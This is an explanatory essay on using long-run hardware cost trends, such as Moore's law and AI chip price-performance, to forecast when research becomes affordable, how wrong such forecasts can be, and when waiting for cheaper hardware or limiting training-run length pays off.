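# Using long-run exponential hardware trends to time research and find bottlenecks

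## What is a long-run hardware trend, and what can a planner ask of it?

A hardware trend is a roughly constant yearly percentage improvement in the cost or performance of a device, sustained for a decade or more. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. This kind of improvement is exponential. Each doubling takes as long as the one before, so the gains multiply and become very large after ten or twenty years.

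Some research projects are infeasible at one date and affordable fifteen years later, mostly because hardware has improved. A planner with reason to trust a hardware trend can estimate roughly how much more computing a fixed budget will buy by then, and decide what to do in the meantime.

### Moore's law in its several versions

Gordon Moore directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which examines the cost of a single component, such as a transistor or a resistor. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain point, the cost per component rises again because more of the finished chips contain a defect. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component.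 In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

This was a bold extrapolation. Moore drew his line through only five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short account of the forecast. The first point was the planar transistor of 1959, which Moore (1995), in *1995 SPIE Speech*, counted as two to the power of zero, or one component. Doubling that every year for sixteen years gives 65,536, which is evidently where the 65,000 came from.

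Moore's forecast held up well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, complexity doubled nine times in the ten years instead of ten. The predicted number of components was therefore twice the actual number, but the date was off by only about a year. In Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore recalled that he had argued only that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy components, so precision had not mattered.

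Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, revised the rate even though the points on his graph still lay close to a yearly doubling. He based the revision on the sources of the growth. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, which wasted less area on isolation and wiring and shrank components to the smallest size the process allowed. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but he thought better design could add another factor of four at most, because the newest memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as possible. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

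A factor of 640 in sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months, so Moore's figure of two years is roughly right, if slightly cautious.

People most often quote a third figure, 18 months. Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from his Intel colleague David House, who was estimating chip speed, which at the time was rising because of faster clocks as well as extra components.

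### From components to price-performance

Most planners need to know price-performance, the amount of computing that one unit of money buys, rather than how many transistors fit on a chip. Many people use "Moore's law" loosely for the long improvement in price-performance, but transistor counts and price-performance can diverge. For decades smaller transistors were also faster, but in the early 2000s heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and designers had to use the extra transistors to build more processors that work in parallel. A program that cannot split its work among many processors gains much less from them.

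AI programs run on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips because their work splits easily into parts that can run in parallel. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts how many arithmetic operations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar buys on these chips. It warns that hardware is only one source of improvement, since better software often brings substantial speed-ups too.

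The newest estimate for AI chips, from the research institute Epoch AI, is that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It appears in *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard on the inputs to AI development, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI used sales and prices for 24 chips. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, then fitted an exponential to the twelve quarterly values.

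A planner should be a little wary of the result. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Growth was also very uneven. It was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. The performance figures are peak numbers from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. For Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, the prices are close to what the companies pay their manufacturers, so those chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

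Three years is also too short to count as a long-run trend, but the same page has a comparison that spans nine years. Nvidia's GB300, which entered the sales data in 2025, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys roughly 37 times as much performance. That is again close to 49% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the agreement suggests that the recent rate is not an anomaly.

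The computing used in the largest AI training runs, each a single long computation that produces an AI model, has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown five times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. At five times a year, it doubles every 5.2 months. For a wider range of models, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010.

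The growth in training compute comes mostly from higher spending rather than better hardware. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training has been growing 3.5 times a year. If developers spend 3.5 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, then computing grows 5.2 times a year. That is about what Epoch AI observes, though this is only a rough check because the periods don't match exactly. Spending cannot grow this fast for long. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to about $28 trillion in ten years.

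### The crossing date

To turn a trend into a date, the planner needs one more quantity. The requirement is the amount of computing, or of some other performance, that an application needs before it works or pays. The threshold is the point at which available performance meets the requirement, and the crossing date is when that happens. If performance grows exponentially from its present level, setting it equal to the requirement and solving for time gives

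$$\text{crossing date} = \text{now} + \frac{\ln(\text{requirement} / \text{present performance})}{\text{growth rate}}$$

The continuous growth rate used here is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For AI chips, that is ln 1.49, or 0.40. Using 0.49 instead would underestimate the wait by almost a fifth.

Requirements are often so far from present performance that planners count the gap in orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. A factor of ten takes 3.32 doublings, so the conversion is a single multiplication:

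| Trend | Doubling time | Years per factor of ten | Gain in ten years, if the trend lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's rate of 1965 | 12 months | 3.3 | 1,000 times |
| The popular 18-month version | 18 months | 5.0 | 100 times |
| Moore's rate of 1975 | 24 months | 6.6 | 32 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 21 months | 5.8 | 54 times |
| Computing in the largest training runs since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 1.4 | 10 million times |

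Confusing a doubling time of 18 months with one of 24 months makes a threefold difference to what the planner expects to be able to buy after ten years.

Suppose a research group has an idea that needs a hundred times the computing of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI lists as that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. If the group can spend only what Grok 4's computing cost, it must wait for chips to get cheaper, which takes 4.6 / 0.40, or about eleven and a half years. If its budget grows as fast as the leading developers' budgets have since 2020, the wait is under three years. Both answers use the formula correctly but assume different budgets, so a forecast that doesn't state its budget is hard to interpret.

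In the same example, an error in the computing requirement has a limited effect because the wait depends on the requirement's logarithm. If the idea turns out to need two hundred times the computing of Grok 4, the fixed-budget date slips by one doubling time, 1.7 years. An error of a factor of ten shifts the date by 5.8 years. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait. Over Epoch AI's confidence interval for that rate, the wait of eleven and a half years could be anything from nine to fifteen. This range doesn't account for the chance that the trend itself changes, as Moore's did.

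Algorithmic progress may also lower the requirement, as less computing is needed each year to reach a given result. The continuous rate of this decline adds to the growth rate in the formula, so a planner who ignores it will set the date too late.

### Unripe time

The idea that a sound project can come too early is older than any of these curves. In the nineteenth century, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, it would have been controlled by a program on punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom. Babbage never finished the machine, and a large model was still under construction when he died in 1871.

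Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, discussed Babbage's case in 1970 while asking whether the time was right for a large effort in AI. The essay *Timing Technology*, which is about why correct technological forecasts rarely help the people who make them, quotes him at length. Michie borrowed the phrase "unripe time" from F. M. Cornford, who had coined it as a joke about Cambridge academic politics, but Michie meant it literally. The public money spent on Babbage was wasted if judged by its tangible return, but the design was sound. Michie wrote that a stored-program digital computer lacked only a way to build fast switching elements, the parts that flip between two states to carry out logic. The vacuum tube provided this most of a century later.

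Michie is generous to Babbage in treating a program on punched cards as a stored program, since in the modern sense a stored program sits in the machine's own memory. His diagnosis doesn't depend on this, but it does benefit from hindsight. Babbage had no curve of switching speeds to extrapolate, and improving gears and levers would not have led to the vacuum tube, so the crossing-date formula would have been no use to him. A planner in 1965 with Moore's graph was much better placed, at least while the industry kept improving the same kind of device.

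Michie also thought the Admiralty's money could have bought something worthwhile. It was too early for a computing industry, but not obviously too early for a working model that wasn't expected to cover its costs. A successful demonstration might have sped up progress once fast switches arrived. Instead, on Michie's account, engineers in the 1940s had to rediscover ideas Babbage had already had.

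### Three questions for a trend

Babbage's case raises the three questions that a hardware trend may help a planner answer. The most direct is when to start. If the same money will buy ten times as much computing in six years, a long calculation may finish sooner if it starts later, and an expensive project may be better postponed. Waiting is risky too, because a crossing date can pass without anyone noticing. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, estimated that someone could have built its Rift headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 by the middle of 2008, but he thought nobody was paying attention.

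A planner can also ask what to prepare while the date is still uncertain. Babbage's working model would have been such preparation. *Timing Technology* argues that a planner who takes Moore's law seriously can get ready to exploit it without knowing exactly when the opportunity will come. The essay is much more pessimistic about entrepreneurs, who usually get one attempt and can be ruined by an error of a few years. A funding agency with many projects and a long horizon can tolerate a date that is accurate only to within a decade.

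A planner can also ask which part of a system lags. When most of the system improves on schedule, the planner can compare each component with the trend to find the one that doesn't, which historians of technology call a reverse salient. For Babbage, it was the switch. The virtual-reality headsets of the 1990s had several, according to Jaron Lanier, who worked on them, because the sensors, displays and batteries all cost too much.

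## How far ahead can a hardware trend be extrapolated?

The crossing-date formula gives a single date, but a planner also needs to know how wrong that date is likely to be. One way to estimate this is hindcasting, which means making forecasts using only the data available at some earlier date, then checking them against what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They also derived a formula for the size of the error, so a planner can put error bars on a new forecast.

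### A random walk with drift

The usual way to fit a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost. This assumes that costs scatter around a fixed line and always return to it, so a bad year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

$$y_s = y_{s-1} + \mu + n_s$$

Here $y_s$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $s$. The drift, $\mu$, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology getting cheaper. $n_s$ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $K$, called the volatility. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage leaves memory chips 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

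To forecast a cost, the planner averages its yearly changes over the last $m$ years and extends that average, called the drift, from the latest cost. The drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out. Comparing Nvidia's P100 with its GB300 nine years later therefore gives the same drift as a full nine-year record of those prices. The planner still needs the years in between to estimate the volatility, and so to judge how far to trust the drift.

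The forecast can go wrong because of future shocks and because the estimated drift is off. Over $t$ years the shocks add up to a variance of $K^2 t$. The drift is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. Extending it over $t$ years multiplies the error by $t$ and the variance by $t^2$. Together these give

$$\text{expected squared error} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The two parts are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. For a ten-year forecast based on 40 years of data, uncertainty about the drift accounts for a fifth of the expected squared error. With five years of data, it accounts for two-thirds. Epoch AI's trend for AI chips is based on about three years of data, and the example in the previous section used it to look eleven and a half years ahead. In that example, uncertainty about the drift contributes about four times as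 much to the expected squared error as future shocks.

The volatility is also an estimate, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which doubles it when $m$ is 5 but hardly changes it when $m$ is 40.

### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each year with at least six years of costs behind it, they used only data available by then to forecast costs in every later year of the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts, nearly all based on less data than a planner would normally have.

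The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many forecasts overlap and long records contribute far more of them than short ones. A 38-year record allows 528 forecasts before the 20-year limit is applied, while a nine-year record allows six. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure and comparing the real errors with the simulated ones. They also found that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results.

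The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. This is probably because of autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock into the next year. Setting $\theta$ to 0.63 for all technologies matched the observed errors well.

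Autocorrelation may not be that strong. When Farmer and Lafond estimated $\theta$ for each technology separately and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. The records are too short to measure $\theta$ well, and the higher value may also partly reflect other problems, such as trends that changed partway through. The higher value is still the safer choice for a planner because it reproduces the errors that forecasters would have made.

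Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the record length $m$ from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. Progress also had a slight tendency to be slower than forecast at long horizons. Up to eleven years ahead, this could easily have been chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of a real bias, but it comes from far fewer technologies.

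Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A fast technology can still cross a cost threshold close to schedule despite large price swings, because the planner divides the error in the logarithm of cost by the drift to get the error in years. Solar panels had a drift of -0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes 23 years, with a standard error of more than nine years. The cost of transistors fell tenfold in under five years, with a standard error of about one year.

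### Time or cumulative production?

A trend fitted only to time leaves out whatever causes the improvement. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by making things.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for predicting technology costs by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law did best. An exponential trend in time came close behind, but did somewhat worse at long horizons. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

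The two laws give similar forecasts because production has usually grown exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, a constant saving per doubling becomes a constant saving per year. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) also found the two laws nearly tied across 51 technologies, even though they gave Wright's law the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

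The laws agree closely in their transistor data. Cumulative production grew at a continuous rate of 0.582 a year, and each 1% increase in production was associated with a cost decrease of about 0.85%. Multiplying these gives a drift of -0.494, close to the measured value of -0.498.

The laws would give different forecasts if production growth changed. If Wright's law is causal and the growth rate of transistor production halved, the drift would also halve, and any given fall in cost would take twice as long. A planner who extrapolates in time therefore assumes that demand will keep growing as it has. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal claim. Cheaper products also sell more, so part of the correlation may come from falling costs raising production.

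### A thousandfold fall in transistor cost

The transistor record in Farmer and Lafond has 38 yearly values, a drift of -0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. On average the cost fell 39% a year, halving about every 17 months. In a typical year the fall was between 23% and 52%.

Suppose an application needs transistors to become a thousand times cheaper. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so at a drift of 0.50 per year the expected wait is 13.8 years. The 38 values give 37 yearly changes, so $t + t^2/m$ is 13.8 + 5.2 = 19.0, and its square root is 4.36. Multiplying that by the volatility gives a standard error of 1.05 in the logarithm of cost, which, divided by the drift, is 2.1 years in the wait.

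With $\theta$ set to 0.63, the standard error rises to 2.8 years. With 0.25 it would be 2.5. The same calculation at other horizons gives:

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Standard error of the date, no autocorrelation | Standard error of the date, $\theta$ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 150 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 13.8 | 1,000 times | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
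| 20 | 22,000 times | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

These figures are approximate because the forecast error keeps growing during the wait. Allowing for that growth, and with autocorrelation, two standard errors either way run from about nine and a half years to about twenty-one and a half. The range is lopsided, so the crossing can come later than forecast by more than it can come early.

This forecast is useful for a project that can tolerate an error of several years. It is close to the best case, because transistors had a long record and their progress was unusually steady for its speed. The range also leaves out uncertainty about the requirement.

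### Selection and sudden breaks

The hindcasts include some real changes of trend, but the sample favors technologies that did well. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the period. They might also have dropped a technology that improved for ten years and then stalled for ten. Researchers are also more likely to compile records for technologies that made impressive progress, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their dataset, which largely overlaps with this one, probably has a strong sample bias.

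I expect the true errors for a technology chosen today to be somewhat larger than the formula's estimates, though we can't tell from the hindcasts by how much.

A break in a trend can be much larger than any earlier deviation from it. For example, the clock speed of Intel's desktop processors (the number of cycles they complete each second) rose 38-fold in under eleven years, from 100 megahertz for a Pentium sold in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz for a Pentium 4 sold by the end of 2004. Another eleven years at that rate would have brought clock speeds above 140 gigahertz, but desktop chips in the mid-2010s ran at 4 or 5 gigahertz.

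Heat became the limit because engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. Doing so had kept a faster chip about as cool as its predecessor of the same size, but transistors had begun to leak current even when switched off. Past clock speeds gave little sign of this limit, and volatility estimated from them would have been far too low. Transistor counts kept rising throughout, so a planner whose program could use many processors at once lost little. A planner who needed a single fast processor was wrong by a factor of about thirty.

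Trends can also change in the planner's favor. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the centers it funds. In January 2008 that cost suddenly began to fall much faster than Moore's law, as the centers switched from Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project, to a new generation of machines.

The decline in genome sequencing costs sped up enough to make any earlier extrapolation useless. A draft genome cost about $10 million in 2004, when NHGRI began funding new methods with the aim of reaching $100,000 in five years. If the cost had halved every two years, it would have been about $1.25 million in 2010 and would have reached $1,000 only around 2031. According to Physics Today, NHGRI put the cost below $40,000 in September 2010. By 2022 it was about $500, according to NHGRI figures republished in DataHub's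 *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

DNA sequencing has the highest volatility of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, 0.83, but those data include the break. A forecaster in 2007 would have had only a few years of much steadier decline to work from, and the error bars would have widened only after the break. That forecaster might have done better by asking whether anyone was developing a different kind of machine, since the NHGRI program was public.

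### The effort behind the trend

A steady trend may also depend on inputs that keep growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year.

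Transistor density kept growing exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers, in part to meet the target set by Moore's law. A model based only on past costs can't account for this. If the effort needed to sustain a trend grows 18-fold every four decades or so, the trend will slow when companies can no longer afford the increase, perhaps with little warning in the cost data.

### Moore's law in 2025 and 2026

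As of 2026, whether Moore's law still holds depends heavily on what one measures. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometer process at the end of 2025. For a chip that mixes logic, memory and analog circuits, TSMC advertises about 15% more density than its previous process offered, whereas earlier generations often came close to doubling density.

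Nvidia's specifications allow a longer comparison. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimeters of silicon. Rubin, the generation that began shipping in 2026, has 336 billion on two large pieces of silicon. If each piece is about 800 square millimeters, close to the most that a lithography machine can print at once, density has risen about eightfold in ten years, doubling every 3.3 years. At Moore's 1975 rate, it would have risen 32-fold. The number of transistors per package has grown faster, doubling about every 2.2 years, because Nvidia now joins two pieces of silicon in each package.

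Cost per transistor has improved least. Manufacturers don't publish it, but chip prices give a rough estimate. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times as many as the P100, and costs about 5.5 times as much. A dollar buys only about two and a half times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier. At Farmer and Lafond's historical drift, it would have bought 90 times as many.

Price is an imperfect stand-in for manufacturing cost. Nvidia's profit margins have widened, and the price of a GB300 includes a lot of expensive memory. Even if these factors had tripled the price, the shortfall would still be more than two standard errors after accounting for autocorrelation. The old transistor trend has almost certainly slowed, at least for chips of this kind.

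Performance per dollar nevertheless rose about 37-fold between the same two chips, because each transistor now contributes about 15 times as much to peak performance. Much of that increase comes from circuits specialized for the matrix arithmetic in AI programs and from using less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors to process. Designers can't cut precision indefinitely, since a number needs at least one bit. Moore lowered his forecast in 1975 for a similar reason. Planners extrapolating the price-performance of AI chips should be less confident of another 37-fold gain than the smooth long-run trend suggests.

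### Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000

Hindcasts test a method on existing data. Forecasts published at the time are a useful check, because the forecasters could not choose the technologies with hindsight. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

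In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge whether the forecasts on the 1967 list had come true. About 80% of those in computing and communication had, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already under way in computing and communication in 1967 and made accurate long-term forecasts possible.

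The difference between fields is striking, but the test was lenient. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Many forecasts were vague. One of the best rated, "pervasive business use of computers," included no number and no date other than 2000. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as much as one that arrived in 1999, so the results are weak evidence about whether a trend can predict a crossing date to within a few years.

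There is also no record of what other experts in 1967 would have said about the same 100 innovations, as Muehlhauser points out. Widespread business computing may have seemed obvious to anyone in the field, even without extrapolating a trend. Kahn and Wiener did not distinguish well between their strong and weak forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but about 45% came true.

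Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one area where they would have expected too little. So trends in computing helped people predict which applications would arrive, but a forecaster who relied on the pace of earlier decades could still have set the dates too late.

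*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) examined nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

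## When does it pay to wait for cheaper hardware?

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out how long a computation must be for it to finish sooner if you wait and start it on faster hardware. They wrote the paper partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

Their planner has a fixed budget, buys one computer and runs the whole job on it. The computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Let $N$ be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today, and $s$ the number of months the planner waits before buying. The later computer is $2^{s/18}$ times as fast, so the job finishes after

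$$t = s + N \cdot 2^{-s/18}$$

Waiting one month adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. From a standing start, it shortens the second by about $N \ln 2 / 18$, or $N/26$ months. If the job would take less than 26 months on today's computer, a month's delay saves less than a month of computing, and the planner should start at once. For a longer job, the planner should wait until the two effects cancel out. Setting the derivative of $t$ to zero gives

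$$s^* = t_c \ln\left(\frac{N}{t_c}\right), \qquad t_c = \frac{18}{\ln 2} \approx 26 \text{ months}$$

The critical time $t_c$ is one divided by the continuous growth rate. The best time to start a job is always when a new computer could finish it in exactly $t_c$, which is 26 months here.

Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on today's hardware. The job finishes earliest if it starts after a year's wait. It then takes 26 months on the new computer, so it finishes about 38 months from now, 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. Even after a 26-month wait, the job would finish no later than if it had started today.

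The same formula gives much larger savings for longer jobs:

| Time needed on today's computer | Best wait | Total time, including the wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months or less | none | unchanged | none |
| 41.2 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3.25 months |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years | 89.5 years |

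An error in the growth rate does little harm. Suppose the planner with the five-year job waits 22 months, but computers double in speed every 36 months instead of every 18. The job then finishes about a month later than if it had started at once. A planner with a ten-year job who made the same mistake about the growth rate would still save two years. The main danger is that the trend stops, because the planner then loses the entire wait.

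The critical time depends on the trend. At Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for AI chips, it is 30 months.

The reasoning also applies outside computing. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) considers when to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away, if a faster ship built later might overtake the first one. Kennedy calls this an incentive trap, because people who always expect a faster ship may never leave. But there is a best departure date, because once the trip is short enough, waiting another year saves less than a year of travel. With growth of 1.4% a year, that date is about 635 years from now and the journey would take 145 years, according to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). The journey is twice as long as one divided by the growth rate, which is 72 years, probably because a ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, so speed grows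 half as fast as the energy available. The departure date is doubtful, because six centuries is far too long to trust a growth rate.

### How long should a training run last?

AI developers face a version of this problem when they decide how long to train a model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, fix the deadline instead of the amount of work. A developer with a set budget must finish by time $T$ and wants to do as much computing as possible before then. If the developer buys chips and starts at time $S$, each dollar buys

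$$F = H_0 e^{gS}(T - S)$$

where $H_0$ is price-performance today and $g$ its continuous growth rate. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of $T - S = 1/g$, the same as the critical time above. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPU price-performance, which makes $g$ 0.281 and the best run 3.55 years long.

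They treat this as an upper limit on training time, because a developer who trains for longer will lose to one who starts later on better chips and finishes on the same day.

Chips aren't the only thing that improves while a developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues put the growth rate of algorithmic progress at 0.54, based on a 44-fold gain in seven years in image recognition. Budgets were growing at a rate of 1.03, much faster than either. The rates add up, so the best run gets much shorter:

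| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| All three, if the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI added the case in the last row in May 2026. A developer who can add chips partway through a training run has no reason to wait for a larger budget before starting, because money that arrives later can still buy chips for the same run. The training method is harder to change once the run has begun, so better algorithms remain a reason to wait.

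In 2025 Epoch AI revised the limit to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. It left out rising budgets because it now thought developers could, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. It also used newer growth rates of 1.35 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms. The limit is one divided by the sum of their natural logarithms (0.30 and 1.10), which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

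Almost four-fifths of the combined rate now comes from algorithms. Replacing the hardware factor of 1.35 a year with the more recent figure of 1.49 shortens the limit only to 8.0 months. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, the limit would be a full year. The case for waiting to train AI therefore depends much more on better algorithms than on cheaper chips, and algorithmic progress is harder to extrapolate.

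### Do developers behave this way?

Past training runs suggest that developers have not chosen run lengths by this calculation. In a set of 95 runs completed by 2023, the average run used a GPU that had been on the market for about two and a half years, which provided roughly half the computing per dollar of the best chip then available. Within a given year, longer runs did not generally use less efficient chips, although they would have if developers had been trading run length against chip efficiency.

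Developers have good reasons not to follow the cost model when they time training runs. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a run that lasts a few months usually doesn't get the developer better chips. The cost model also charges the full price of the chips to a single run, although the owner can reuse them or rent them out afterwards. Developers probably care more about whether the AI model is still improving, and about how much attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later.

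These objections show that the model describes developers' decisions poorly. They weaken the limit itself less, because it only requires that a run started later would do better than a very long one. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeded the 5.4-month version of the limit that combined hardware, algorithms and budgets, but was well within the other versions.

Later data support the same reading. Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. If runs had already been the best length, developers would have had no reason to keep lengthening them so steadily. On that trend, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Until they do, the data provide little evidence about whether the limit is real. A competitive run lasting much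 more than 14 months would be strong evidence against it.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the limit on their length could slow that growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

### Renting, rivals and the value of an early result

Both formulas assume that the planner buys hardware. A planner who rents it can use a thousand machines for a day instead of one machine for a thousand days, provided the job can be split across them and the cloud company has enough machines. Sevilla and colleagues say their model doesn't apply to rented hardware. A renter with a fixed deadline should wait until shortly before it, then run the job on as many chips as possible.

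Without a deadline, something else has to stop the renter from waiting forever, since computing will always be cheaper next year. That is the value of having the result sooner. Suppose the result is worth $V$, the job currently costs $C$, and the cost falls at a continuous rate $g$. The planner discounts later results and later payments at a rate $r$. A short delay saves money at a rate of $(g + r)C$ a year, because the job gets cheaper and the bill arrives later. It also loses value at a rate of $rV$. The planner should start when these are equal:

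$$\frac{C}{V} = \frac{r}{r + g}$$

With a $g$ of 0.40 for AI chips and a discount rate of 10%, the planner should wait until the job costs a fifth of what the result is worth. That is much stricter than waiting only until the job would break even.

Waiting loses more value when competitors are working on the same problem. If the value of the result halves every year, $r$ is about 0.7, and the planner should start when the cost falls to 64% of the value. If only the first team to finish gets anything, the planner may need to start even earlier. A fixed discount rate is then a poor model, because a rival's announcement can wipe out the whole value at once.

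Uncertainty about future prices is another reason to wait. Suppose a job costs $10 million and its result is worth $11 million. Next year the job will cost either $6 million or $14 million, with equal odds. Starting now gains $1 million. A planner who waits can run the job if the cost falls, gaining $5 million, and abandon it if the cost rises. The expected gain from waiting is $2.5 million, ignoring any loss from the year's delay, even though the expected cost of the job is still $10 million.

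Economists call this extra gain the option value of waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) derives the best time to start an irreversible project when its cost and benefits both change unpredictably. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. This result holds even if costs aren't trending downward, so a planner with an uncertain hardware forecast has two separate reasons to delay, the expected fall in prices and the uncertainty itself.

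Option value is a reason to wait only if the planner learns something by waiting. A planner will learn next year's chip prices whether or not the project has begun, but the difficulty of the problem may become clear only when someone tries to solve it.

### What a planner can't learn or buy later

The value of $N$ is often a guess, and a small trial is usually the cheapest way to improve it. Trials also uncover problems that faster hardware won't solve. Hardware failures kept interrupting Meta's training of its OPT language model, and Sevilla and colleagues cite the project's logbook as evidence that the team could not train continuously for more than a day or two on 128 machines. A team that postponed all work until chips were cheaper would still have had to learn to handle such failures, while a much larger machine sat idle.

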